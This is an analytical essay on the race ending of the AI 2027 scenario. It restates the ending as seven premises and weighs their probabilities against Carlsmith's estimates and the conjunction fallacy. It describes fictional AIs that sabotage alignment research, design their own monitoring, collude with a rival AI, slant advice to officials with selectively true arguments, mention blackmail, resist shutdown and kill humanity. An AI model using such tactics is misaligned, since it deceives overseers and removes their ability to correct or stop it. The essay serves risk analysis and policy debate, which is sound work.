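# How the AI 2027 race ending gets from superintelligence to human extinction

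## The AI 2027 scenario and its race ending

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence in the form of a story. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants, and by December 2027 AI has reached superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American AI company falls back on a less capable system that its staff can monitor, and humans remain in charge. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them, and by the end of 2030 no human is alive.

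Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained the motive for writing the scenario in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. Many people said that some sort of AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. A concrete story lets critics point to where they think events would go differently.

### Who wrote it, and what they claim for it

Daniel Kokotajlo led the project. He had worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later founded the AI Futures Project, the small non-profit that published the scenario on 3 April 2025. His reputation as a forecaster rests partly on a scenario from August 2021, which anticipated AI models that reason step by step and American controls on chip exports, though it also got many things wrong. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an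 American research institute. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024. The authors worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They report that they were not aiming at any particular outcome. They reached the race ending first, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation, and later added the slowdown branch to show how things might go better from roughly the same start. Lifland recalls that they tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

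The text also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 people spend four hours in each exercise playing out the arrival of advanced AI, starting from April 2027 in the story. In some runs the AI follows human intentions, in others it does not, and a few end in a world war. The organisers start in April 2027 because it is the last period of the scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The race ending begins six months later. The exercises may well show how informed people would behave in a crisis, but they are a much weaker guide to how a superintelligence would behave, because all the players are human.

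AI 2027 describes its goal as predictive accuracy, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent a misreading of the title. Their modal year for human-level AI, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long tail, 2027 can be more likely than any other year while most of the probability falls on the years after it. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030, but the story places it in March 2027.

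AI 2027 does not present its plot as likely to come true as written. "We're not particularly attached to this particular scenario," it says just before the endings divide, and it compares guessing the strategy of a superintelligent AI to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. Lifland says that he and his coauthors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions (when the AI arrives, whether it shares human goals, how far governments step in), and then had to fill in specifics that they knew were individually improbable. The probability of all the specifics occurring together is tiny, but that is true of any detailed story about the future, so it is not much of an objection by itself. It is more useful to ask whether the same causes would produce the same result by a different route.

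### Agent-4 and the vote

In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain competes with a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to do AI research, so each generation helps build the next. China stays close behind, partly because its spies steal an OpenBrain model in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed.

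Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its developers intended. The term doesn't imply malice or malfunction. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process can't distinguish being honest from appearing honest. Agent-3, the model before it, was also misaligned but wasn't plotting anything. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. AI 2027 summarises its drives as doing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. It has almost no concern for human preferences, much as most people have almost none for those of insects.

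OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, but none of it is conclusive:

- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks (work on making AIs share human goals) goes up. Noise ought to make a model worse. An improvement suggests that the undisturbed model was spending effort on sabotage.
- Probes that read the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes in the middle of unrelated work. The probes also raise false alarms.
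- Experiments on models that the researchers made misaligned on purpose suggest that existing methods could neither remove such goals nor reliably detect them. So a clean test record would prove little, but neither does the result establish that Agent-4 is misaligned.

In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives in response. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem.

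### The goal of Agent-5

OpenBrain now has Agent-4 do the research for its own successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 therefore faces the problem its makers failed to solve, which is how to build a more capable system that shares its builder's goals. Agent-4 also has many conflicting drives rather than a clear set of goals to pass on, and deciding which are its real aims and which are mere habits is as much a philosophical question as a technical one.

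Agent-4 mostly puts the question off. It designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. This means accumulating power and resources and eliminating threats, so that Agent-4 can grow and flourish in whatever way it turns out to want.

This goal neither targets people nor protects them. They could still be in Agent-4's way because they occupy land and resources it could use, and they are a danger to it for as long as they can switch it off. Lifland describes the AIs as having come to want, for their own sake, things that are useful for nearly any purpose, such as power and security. Speaking from memory, he put the chance of that outcome at "maybe 10% or 20%", and added that any specific guess about an AI's goals was unlikely to be right. That figure is a reason not to treat Agent-5's goal as a prediction, but it does not show how many of the other possible goals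 would also lead to human extinction.

### The ending in dates

The steps of the race ending, as *AI 2027* dates them, are these.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally, and the Oversight Committee grants it more autonomy. The President passes up a Chinese offer of a pause treaty. |
| December 2027 | Senior officials gain direct access to Agent-5 and come to rely on it. This is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. |
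| Early to mid-2028 | DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is misaligned too, and agrees with Agent-5 to support each other's interests against the humans. |
| Mid-2028 | Authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and the system for monitoring it no longer works. OpenBrain releases it to the public. |
| 2028 | Each country's AI warns its military about the other side's new weapons. Both countries bring AI into their armed forces and open special economic zones (SEZs), where AIs plan new factories and governments waive regulation. |
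| End of 2028 | The zones turn out a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs. |
| Late 2029 | New zones open around the world. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of a job. |
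| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into human areas and for about three months builds around the people there. |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains. |
| By 2035 | Robots have spread through the solar system. Data centres and laboratories cover the Earth, along with bioengineered human-like creatures that approve of everything. |

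The 2030 chapter is titled "Takeover", which can mislead. In the sense that matters for the argument, a takeover happens when AIs gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. AI 2027 dates this to about two and a half years before the killing, when the economy is booming and most people are pleased with how things are going. Extinction is the death of every human, and the brain scans in storage at the end of the story do not count as survivors.

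Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates these events in much the same way. He lists several things people might be forecasting, including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome; a visible takeover; and the point at which everyone is physically dead. The first two may be gradual and hard to date, unlike the third. An argument for takeover is therefore only part of an argument for extinction, and someone can accept the scenario as far as 2029 and still doubt what happens in 2030.

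### Where the authors stand now

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%. They judged that the leading Chinese company was some months behind, as in the scenario, but that the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had it beginning to do in mid-2026. This record is respectable, but it covers the part of the scenario that *AI 2027* described as substantially more grounded than the rest, and it does not test anything in the table above.

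The AI Futures Project released a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026, between these two assessments. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, it is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Extinction scenarios then received wide news coverage in September 2026. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence without adequately addressing the risks. Prompted by a warning from Anthropic, Scribner (2026) explained to Axios readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all* how the worst fears might come true. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported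 that several executives had endorsed slowing development for safety reasons and that arguments over the plausibility of such scenarios had intensified. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his written record of the talk, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he guessed that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

Six weeks later, he and his colleagues had moved their forecasts much earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive of their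 model forecasts, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define that milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

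These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. The authors want a slowdown, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Others changed their forecasts less in response to the same evidence. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR measured only the automation of AI research. An AI that outdoes every human at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could outdo every human at everything, and gathering that data could take a long time. If so, faster AI research is weak evidence that superintelligence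 will arrive soon.

The race ending depends on this step. Agent-5 has had explicit training only in AI research, but AI 2027 says it can quickly teach itself to exceed the top human experts in other fields using easily available materials. Its skill at politics, weapons design and running factories all comes from this self-teaching. If Tadepalli is right about the bottleneck, OpenBrain could have its superhuman researcher on schedule and still wait years for an AI that could do what Agent-5 does in 2028.

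## The ending restated as an argument in seven premises

Without its names and dates, the race ending is an argument with seven premises:

1. A misaligned superintelligence exists, and its builders think it is safe.
2. The people in charge give it trust and autonomy.
3. After some date they can no longer take these back.
4. The AI gains physical means, such as factories, robots and weapons, that do not depend on humans.
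5. No AI of comparable strength takes the humans' side.
6. The AI can kill nearly everyone before they can respond.
7. It has sufficient reason to do so.

*AI 2027* never lists these premises, and it gives them very unequal space. Premise 2 fills most of November and December 2027, while Premise 7 gets about half a sentence, in which Consensus-1 "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment". *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke speakers' arguments about AI risk into premises and conclusions, and found that 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. A premise can be even easier to miss in a story than in a speech, because readers see the event happen and may not ask whether it had to.

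In the list, "its builders" means the people at OpenBrain who make the decisions, since several of the company's safety researchers never believe that Agent-4 is safe. "The AI" covers more than one system, because Agent-5 wins the officials' trust but Consensus-1 does the killing. The argument can treat these systems as one only if each AI succeeds, as OpenBrain did not, in giving its successor goals it would accept.

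Premises 1 to 5 together imply that the AI takes over. The first three establish only that officials cannot withdraw the AI's authority. People could still cut off its electricity and spare parts as long as its power stations and chip factories need human crews, and premise 4 removes that option. Premise 5 rules out using another AI to win back control.

Extinction also needs premises 6 and 7. An AI that could kill everyone but has no sufficient reason to do so leaves humans alive at its discretion, perhaps permanently. An AI that has the reason but not the ability might start a war and lose. A sufficient reason is one that outweighs whatever counts against killing, and misalignment alone does not supply one. Premise 6 requires only the death of *nearly* everyone, because the survivors would then face an AI that already controls the factories and drones (premise 4). Without that control,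 the AI could not easily hunt down the survivors, and it would have killed the people who kept its machines running, which is a strong reason not to start.

### Telling the argument from the plot

Without a *required step*, the conclusion no longer follows. A *replaceable step* serves a necessary function that something else could have served. A *story detail* can be removed without weakening the argument.

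Two tests show whether a step is required, replaceable, or only a story detail. The deletion test removes the step and leaves everything else unchanged. If the conclusion still follows, the step is a story detail. If it doesn't, the substitution test puts a different event in its place. The step is replaceable if some other event, possible in the same circumstances, would restore the conclusion, and required if none would.

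The devices Agent-5 uses to direct factory construction are a trivial example of a replaceable detail. In 2028 it directs workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, which overlay instructions on what the workers see. Without the glasses, workers could read the instructions on their phones, and the factories would still be built. Without the phones as well, Agent-5 could use loudspeakers or foremen with printed plans. It does need some way to instruct its workers for as long as they are human.

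For almost any step, whether it looks optional or indispensable depends on how broadly it is described. To avoid this problem, the seven premises describe only the function of each step, so they don't mention zones, treaties or chemical sprays.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable, because two things cannot both happen more often than either one happens. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority of their subjects ranked Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

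Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Other participants judged the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people are given a possible cause, they consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the pair.

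Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students who read that a suspect under investigation had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police ranked this as more likely, on average, than other students ranked the claim that he had killed an employee, with no motive given. The race ending has many links of this kind, with the arms race explaining the factories, the factories explaining the crowding, and the crowding explaining the killing. If readers finish it more worried than they began, some of that change may come from the plot's coherence.

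However, the conjunction rule does not count against the conclusion. The complete story cannot be more probable than the seven premises together, and the premises cannot be more probable than human extinction by AI in any manner. So the story's probability, however low, is only a minimum for the other two.

Tversky and Kahneman grant that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probability. The reason *AI 2027* gives for being concrete fits the uses they allow. *AI 2027* could have ended its story with the abstract claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win, but by its own account this would have lost much of the project's value. Such a claim would teach little, because it gives critics no particular step to dispute. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote out extinction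 stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for much the same reason, to answer the "but how?" that keeps coming up in policy debates. *AI 2027* also has the more ambitious stated aim of predictive accuracy, and the warning about scenarios does apply to that aim.

### Multiplying the premises

The probability that all seven premises hold is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(7 given 1 to 6).

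Multiplying in this way does not assume that the events are independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out for a similar calculation. Each factor is already conditional on the ones before it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a probability of 0.8 given those before it. Extinction, which needs all seven, then has a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. Takeover, which needs only five, has a probability of about 0.33. At 0.9 each, the figures are about 0.48 for extinction and 0.59 for takeover. So someone can think every step very likely and still expect humanity to survive.

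Alternative routes, however, make the conclusion more probable. If a premise can come true in three independent ways, each with probability 0.5, it fails only when all three fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Seven such premises would all hold with probability 0.39. A story describes only one way for each premise, and the chance that all seven happen as described is 0.5⁷, which is under 1%. In this example, the conclusion is about fifty times as probable as the story.

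The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the story "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argues that it uses narrative technique where it should use forecasting. He also cites the Linda problem. He then supposes that the plot needs eight independent events and gives each a chance of one in 20, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight happening is about 4 in 100 billion. He does not list the eight, but the unlikely events he mentions include reliable AI agents, very specific political choices and humans being defeated without resisting.

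Any such estimate of the chance that the scenario unfolds "as advertised" will be tiny, and the scenario's authors would agree. Marcus also says that the whole scenario fails if any single step does. That is true of the plot, but it is true of the argument only if every step is required, and he does not consider whether something else could replace a step. Several of his doubts are about timing. A delay would change the dates in the story, but none of the seven premises contains a date. Delay could still matter indirectly if researchers used the extra years to make premise 1 false. His more damaging objections are to particular premises. He questions, for example, whether an AI would ever develop its own drives or choose to turn on people.

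The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher long known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had earlier used the Istanbul result in *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who pile detail onto their predictions. But he also thinks that people misuse the lesson by splitting an event into many stages, multiplying the probabilities, and presenting the small result as a discovery. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

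Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%. Trump's success at the early stages was evidence that Silver had misjudged the contest, including the later stages.

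A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each premise has a probability of 0.95 in the careless case and 0.65 in the careful one. Each premise still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the probability that all seven hold is half of 0.95⁷ plus half of 0.65⁷, or about 0.37 instead of 0.21. The premises of the race ending are probably linked in a similar way, since a government that gives an AI autonomy without being able to check it is also more likely to let the AI build factories.

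In 2025, Marcus thought it unlikely that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of the year, and said that every later statement in the story rested on this. Lifland and his colleagues' latest figures put the AI-driven speed-up in research ahead of the scenario. If this longshot was one of the eight, his method would raise the total probability 20-fold, which would still leave it negligible. But someone who had really given it one chance in 20 should also rethink the other seven.

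Yudkowsky also complains that people shy away from extreme probabilities. A forecaster who never gives a premise more than 0.8 will get at most 0.51 from an argument with three premises, 0.21 from one with seven, and 0.04 from one with fourteen, even if all three arguments describe the same event.

These objections apply to the numbers people put in, since the multiplication itself is sound. Jeff Kaufman gave roughly this reply after Yudkowsky cited Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case. Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional, and he had left out alternative paths because he thought one path was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

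*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that counting routes can also mislead. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, not the 100% you get by adding them up. The chance is lower still when routes share a cause. Three routes at 50% each have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent, but only a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. Correlation between routes to the same stage therefore lowers the total probability, even though correlation between the stages of an argument raises it.

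### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the premises of an argument like this is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

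| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Nearest premises of the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 1 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 1 and 2 |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 1 |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 2 |
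| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 3, 4 and 5 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warns that the figures are unstable. The original result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end guesses for the premises.

The two arguments differ in the last row. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Such an event need not kill anyone, and leaving people comfortable but permanently powerless could qualify. His 5% is therefore close to an estimate of the probability of takeover, not of extinction. He discusses killing as one possible means of disempowering people, not as a consequence of their disempowerment.

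Much of Carlsmith's doubt about his fourth premise arises because he expects people to see a good number of smaller failures first and respond to them. Agent-5 gives almost no such warning, because it behaves well for as long as bad behaviour would be risky. Carlsmith allows for this, noting that a misaligned system with long-term goals might still be waiting for an opportunity long after its release.

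He anticipated the complaints about multiplication and recast the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, to check whether the number of premises was driving the result. He again got about 5%, but the check is weak because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across versions. He also calls the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

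Likewise, the 0.21 from the seven premises would be the probability of extinction by this route alone, and the probability from any other routes would be added to it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how to add routes without counting anything twice. Its formula for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Both routes require transformative AI (p₁) and an AI takeover (p₂), plus a further failure that differs between them. The factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second route to cases the first does not cover.

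Years before he co-wrote AI 2027, Lifland argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk may bias readers towards estimates that are too low. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that a series of things will all go wrong. One could instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which may require a series of things to go right. If safety requires seven successes, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability of being safe is about 0.21.

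The right series depends on what happens if nobody does anything further, and that changes during the race ending. In November 2027, Agent-5 gains power only when officials grant it something, so they could still hold it back by refusing. By 2029, the AIs have their own factories and no rival, and humans, rather than the AIs, would need a long run of successes.

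## How Agent-5 becomes indispensable to officials

Premise 2 of the argument requires the people in charge to trust a misaligned AI and let it act freely. In the race ending, this happens in about two months, without a coup. It leads to capture, in which officials are nominally in charge of an AI but in practice do what it advises. *AI 2027* borrows the word from regulation, where a captured agency keeps its legal powers but its decisions come to suit the company it is supposed to police.

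### From the company to the Cabinet

Agent-5 starts inside OpenBrain in November 2027. It learns the company's politics from internal emails and Slack messages, and soon handles them more skillfully than any group of humans could. Its main target is the Oversight Committee, which had voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop using it or grant it more autonomy. It makes sure that none of the first kind appears, and quickly supplies polished evidence of the second.

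The committee has little independent evidence about Agent-5. OpenBrain still uses older models to monitor it, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. According to *AI 2027*, the committee isn't hard to persuade, because it already thinks things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. That seems right for the six members who voted to continue. The story doesn't explain whether or how the other four were persuaded, but it describes the committee as jubilant a month later.

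Copies of Agent-5 then show the committee prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop very profitable products and help OpenBrain deal with the federal bureaucracy. It could also work with the military to design weapons and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. OpenBrain grants it more autonomy in all these areas but keeps the monitoring system in place, so humans formally give up very little control.

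In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. They talk to its charismatic avatars by video, almost all of them for hours every day. Separate groups of copies on secure servers handle classified material. Within a few months Agent-5 will know everything of consequence that happens in OpenBrain and the government. It now begins to use its position for the first time, by shading its advice and trading favours. For example, it might tell an official that a senator is interested in a project and suggest that the two could help each other.

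A few people point out that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for actions that would go against its own interests. They are right, but their evidence is circumstantial, and others remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes that did not come true. Those failed warnings are a fair reason to trust the critics' forecasts less, but they are weak evidence of whether Agent-5 is biased. The months without an incident are also weak evidence that Agent-5 is safe, because it would not have misbehaved by now even if it were misaligned.

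### Good advice, attachment, information and coercion

The story combines four kinds of influence that could exist separately. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, they grow fond of it, they depend on it for information, and it may threaten one or two of them.

Agent-5 could not capture officials without giving good advice, because they would drop an adviser who kept losing them money or votes, however charming it was. The trust it earns also spreads to other kinds of decisions. Earlier in the story, OpenBrain's staff are wary of deferring to Agent-3, but become less so as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. An official who trusts Agent-5 on an arms treaty because it was right about last month's budget vote is making a similar leap, because it may take years to find out whether the treaty advice was right.

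To capture the officials, Agent-5 needs some control over information as well as a record of good advice. It gains at their expense only when they follow advice that goes against their interests, so they must be unable to tell which advice that is. Agent-5 can manage this without censorship if it is their main source on the few questions where its interests differ from theirs, such as whether Agent-5 can be trusted.

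Attachment makes officials slower to check Agent-5 and more reluctant to give it up. In *AI 2027*, losing access would feel like losing one's laptop and one's best friend at once. Practical dependence alone would probably make Agent-5 indispensable, though friendship may well speed this up. Governments depend on payroll systems and power grids without affection for them, and an official with no fondness for Agent-5 would still hesitate to work without it while rivals kept theirs.

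Coercion appears only in one aside, which says Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. This is a strange risk for such a cautious AI, since the victim would know about the blackmail and could tell others. It also isn't necessary to the plot, because Agent-5 could work around one stubborn official through colleagues. Coercion couldn't easily replace trust either, because an AI able to threaten a whole government would already have the power it is trying to get through capture.

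### One official and one decision

Suppose a deputy energy secretary must decide whether the power plants that supply AI data centres should keep crews who can cut the power by hand. She asks Agent-5 for a paper on the options. Ten true considerations bear on the choice, five for keeping the crews and five for automating the plants. Each, taken alone, would double the odds in favour of its side. A paper that included all ten would leave her at even odds.

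Every sentence in Agent-5's paper is accurate, but the paper gives all five reasons for automation and only two for keeping the crews. The odds are now 2⁵ to 2², or 8 to 1, so she is 89% confident that automation is better. The paper also proposes a compromise in which a small crew acts when Agent-5 raises an alarm. Choosing this would feel prudent, but the crew would be no protection against Agent-5, because Agent-5 controls the alarm.

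She is careful, so she asks for two more opinions, from an analyst on her staff and from a colleague at the Defense Department. Both have consulted Agent-5 and favour automation for the same reasons, so their opinions add no evidence to the first paper. If she treats the three opinions as independent anyway, the odds rise to 8³, or 512, to 1, and she is more than 99% confident.

She won't learn of the mistake from experience either. The plants run well and save money, which makes her trust Agent-5 more. The problem appears only if someone tries to cut the power. Suppose she makes 200 such decisions in a year and Agent-5 slants its advice on four of them. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four, and would then have to notice that a paper with no errors leaves out three arguments.

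Advice that doesn't pass through Agent-5 could save the official. A retired grid engineer, or a second AI with no stake in the answer, might immediately ask what happens if the government wants to switch a data centre off. Agent-5's trick works only as long as she gets no such advice or has learned to ignore it.

### Would a typical lobbyist be enough?

*AI 2027* says its story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as "a typical corporate lobbyist". It doubts that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into whatever it wanted.

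Scott Alexander recalls in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion and ended up "weakly predicting it's possible". He compares Bill Clinton's charisma to Usain Bolt's speed. Each man is at the far end of a bell curve, and how far that end extends depends on the number of people, not on a law of nature. It would be a strange coincidence if the best human persuader had reached the limit of what is possible. This is a good argument that better persuaders could exist, but it doesn't show how much more they would achieve, since listeners also have their own interests and can listen to other people. Alexander, too, thinks the scenario would change little without superhuman persuasion.

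The President's rejection of the pause treaty supports them. In November the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for the treaty, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's human executives talk the President out of it, asking him why he should stop while he is winning. For most of November and December, Agent-5 likewise has to keep a government on the course it has already chosen, which is usually easier than getting it to change course.

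However, the claim implies only that Agent-5 would have less political skill. Agent-5 would still need its technical superiority to hide evidence from OpenBrain's researchers, which no lobbyist could do. It would also keep its position with officials, who believe that it works for them. They discount what a lobbyist says because they know who is paying for it. Agent-5 also writes the analysis that officials would otherwise use to check a lobbyist's claims, and it does this in every important office at once.

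Alex Kastner, a contributor at the AI Futures Project, wrote a related scenario in which Agent-5 secretly serves OpenBrain's chief executive. Kastner tentatively thinks that an AI no better at politics than the best humans would have a good chance of succeeding in that scenario, if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

Readers of that scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, disagreed about this. One argued that a million humanoid robots could beat the US Army without fighting better than human experts, and that Agent-5 has similar numbers. The analogy only partly holds, because the force of a million robots adds up, while a million copies of Agent-5 can reach everyone but are no more persuasive to any one senator than a single copy. Another reader objected that nobody has explained how an AI gets from nudging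 large groups to persuading particular people to do particular things. That is a serious problem for a plan based on social media, but it matters less in the race ending, where those people ask Agent-5 what they should do.

An ordinary lobbyist also meets organised resistance, and often loses to it. Much of the AI industry wanted Congress to use its annual defence bill to override state AI laws, but in December 2025 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Congress had dropped the plan. About a week later it reported that the governor of New York was proposing to replace the whole text of the state's AI safety bill with language from California's law, an outcome the industry could accept. Both disputes were over much smaller questions than who controls a superintelligence.

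Agent-5's position deals with some sources of resistance better than others:

- **Rival agencies and companies.** One department's analysts can normally expose another's bad advice. They can't do this if both departments rely on Agent-5. Competing companies are harder to silence, and *AI 2027 Response* objects that the scenario overlooks the political influence of firms such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the story OpenBrain's competitors do push for regulation in July 2027, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. Closer competitors might do better. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind, on the grounds that several companies were in fact contending for the lead.
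- **The opposition party.** In October, many legislators, especially in the opposition, say that stopping AI is their top priority, and Congress sends out subpoenas. By the end of December politics has become "friendlier and less partisan". The story does not explain why the opposition gave up an issue that was working for it, when polls in July had 60% of Americans disapproving of OpenBrain. A booming economy would help to explain it, but a typical lobbyist could hardly have arranged that.
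- **The press.** Journalists need documents or witnesses. The October leak was possible because worried researchers had written a memo about real anomalies, and Agent-5 leaves no anomalies to write about. Even that leak did not end the use of Agent-4.
- **The courts.** Judges can order a government to stop without first becoming convinced that an AI is misaligned, and they need not consult Agent-5 to do so. But somebody has to bring a case, and a lawsuit can easily outlast the two months in which officials hand over control.
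- **Officials who distrust one another.** This can help Agent-5, since two people who will not speak to each other may both speak to it. It can also hurt. An official who learns from Agent-5 what a senator wants should wonder what the senator is learning in return. The President in the story is already used to flatterers who betray him later, and had worried in August that AIs might be doing the same.

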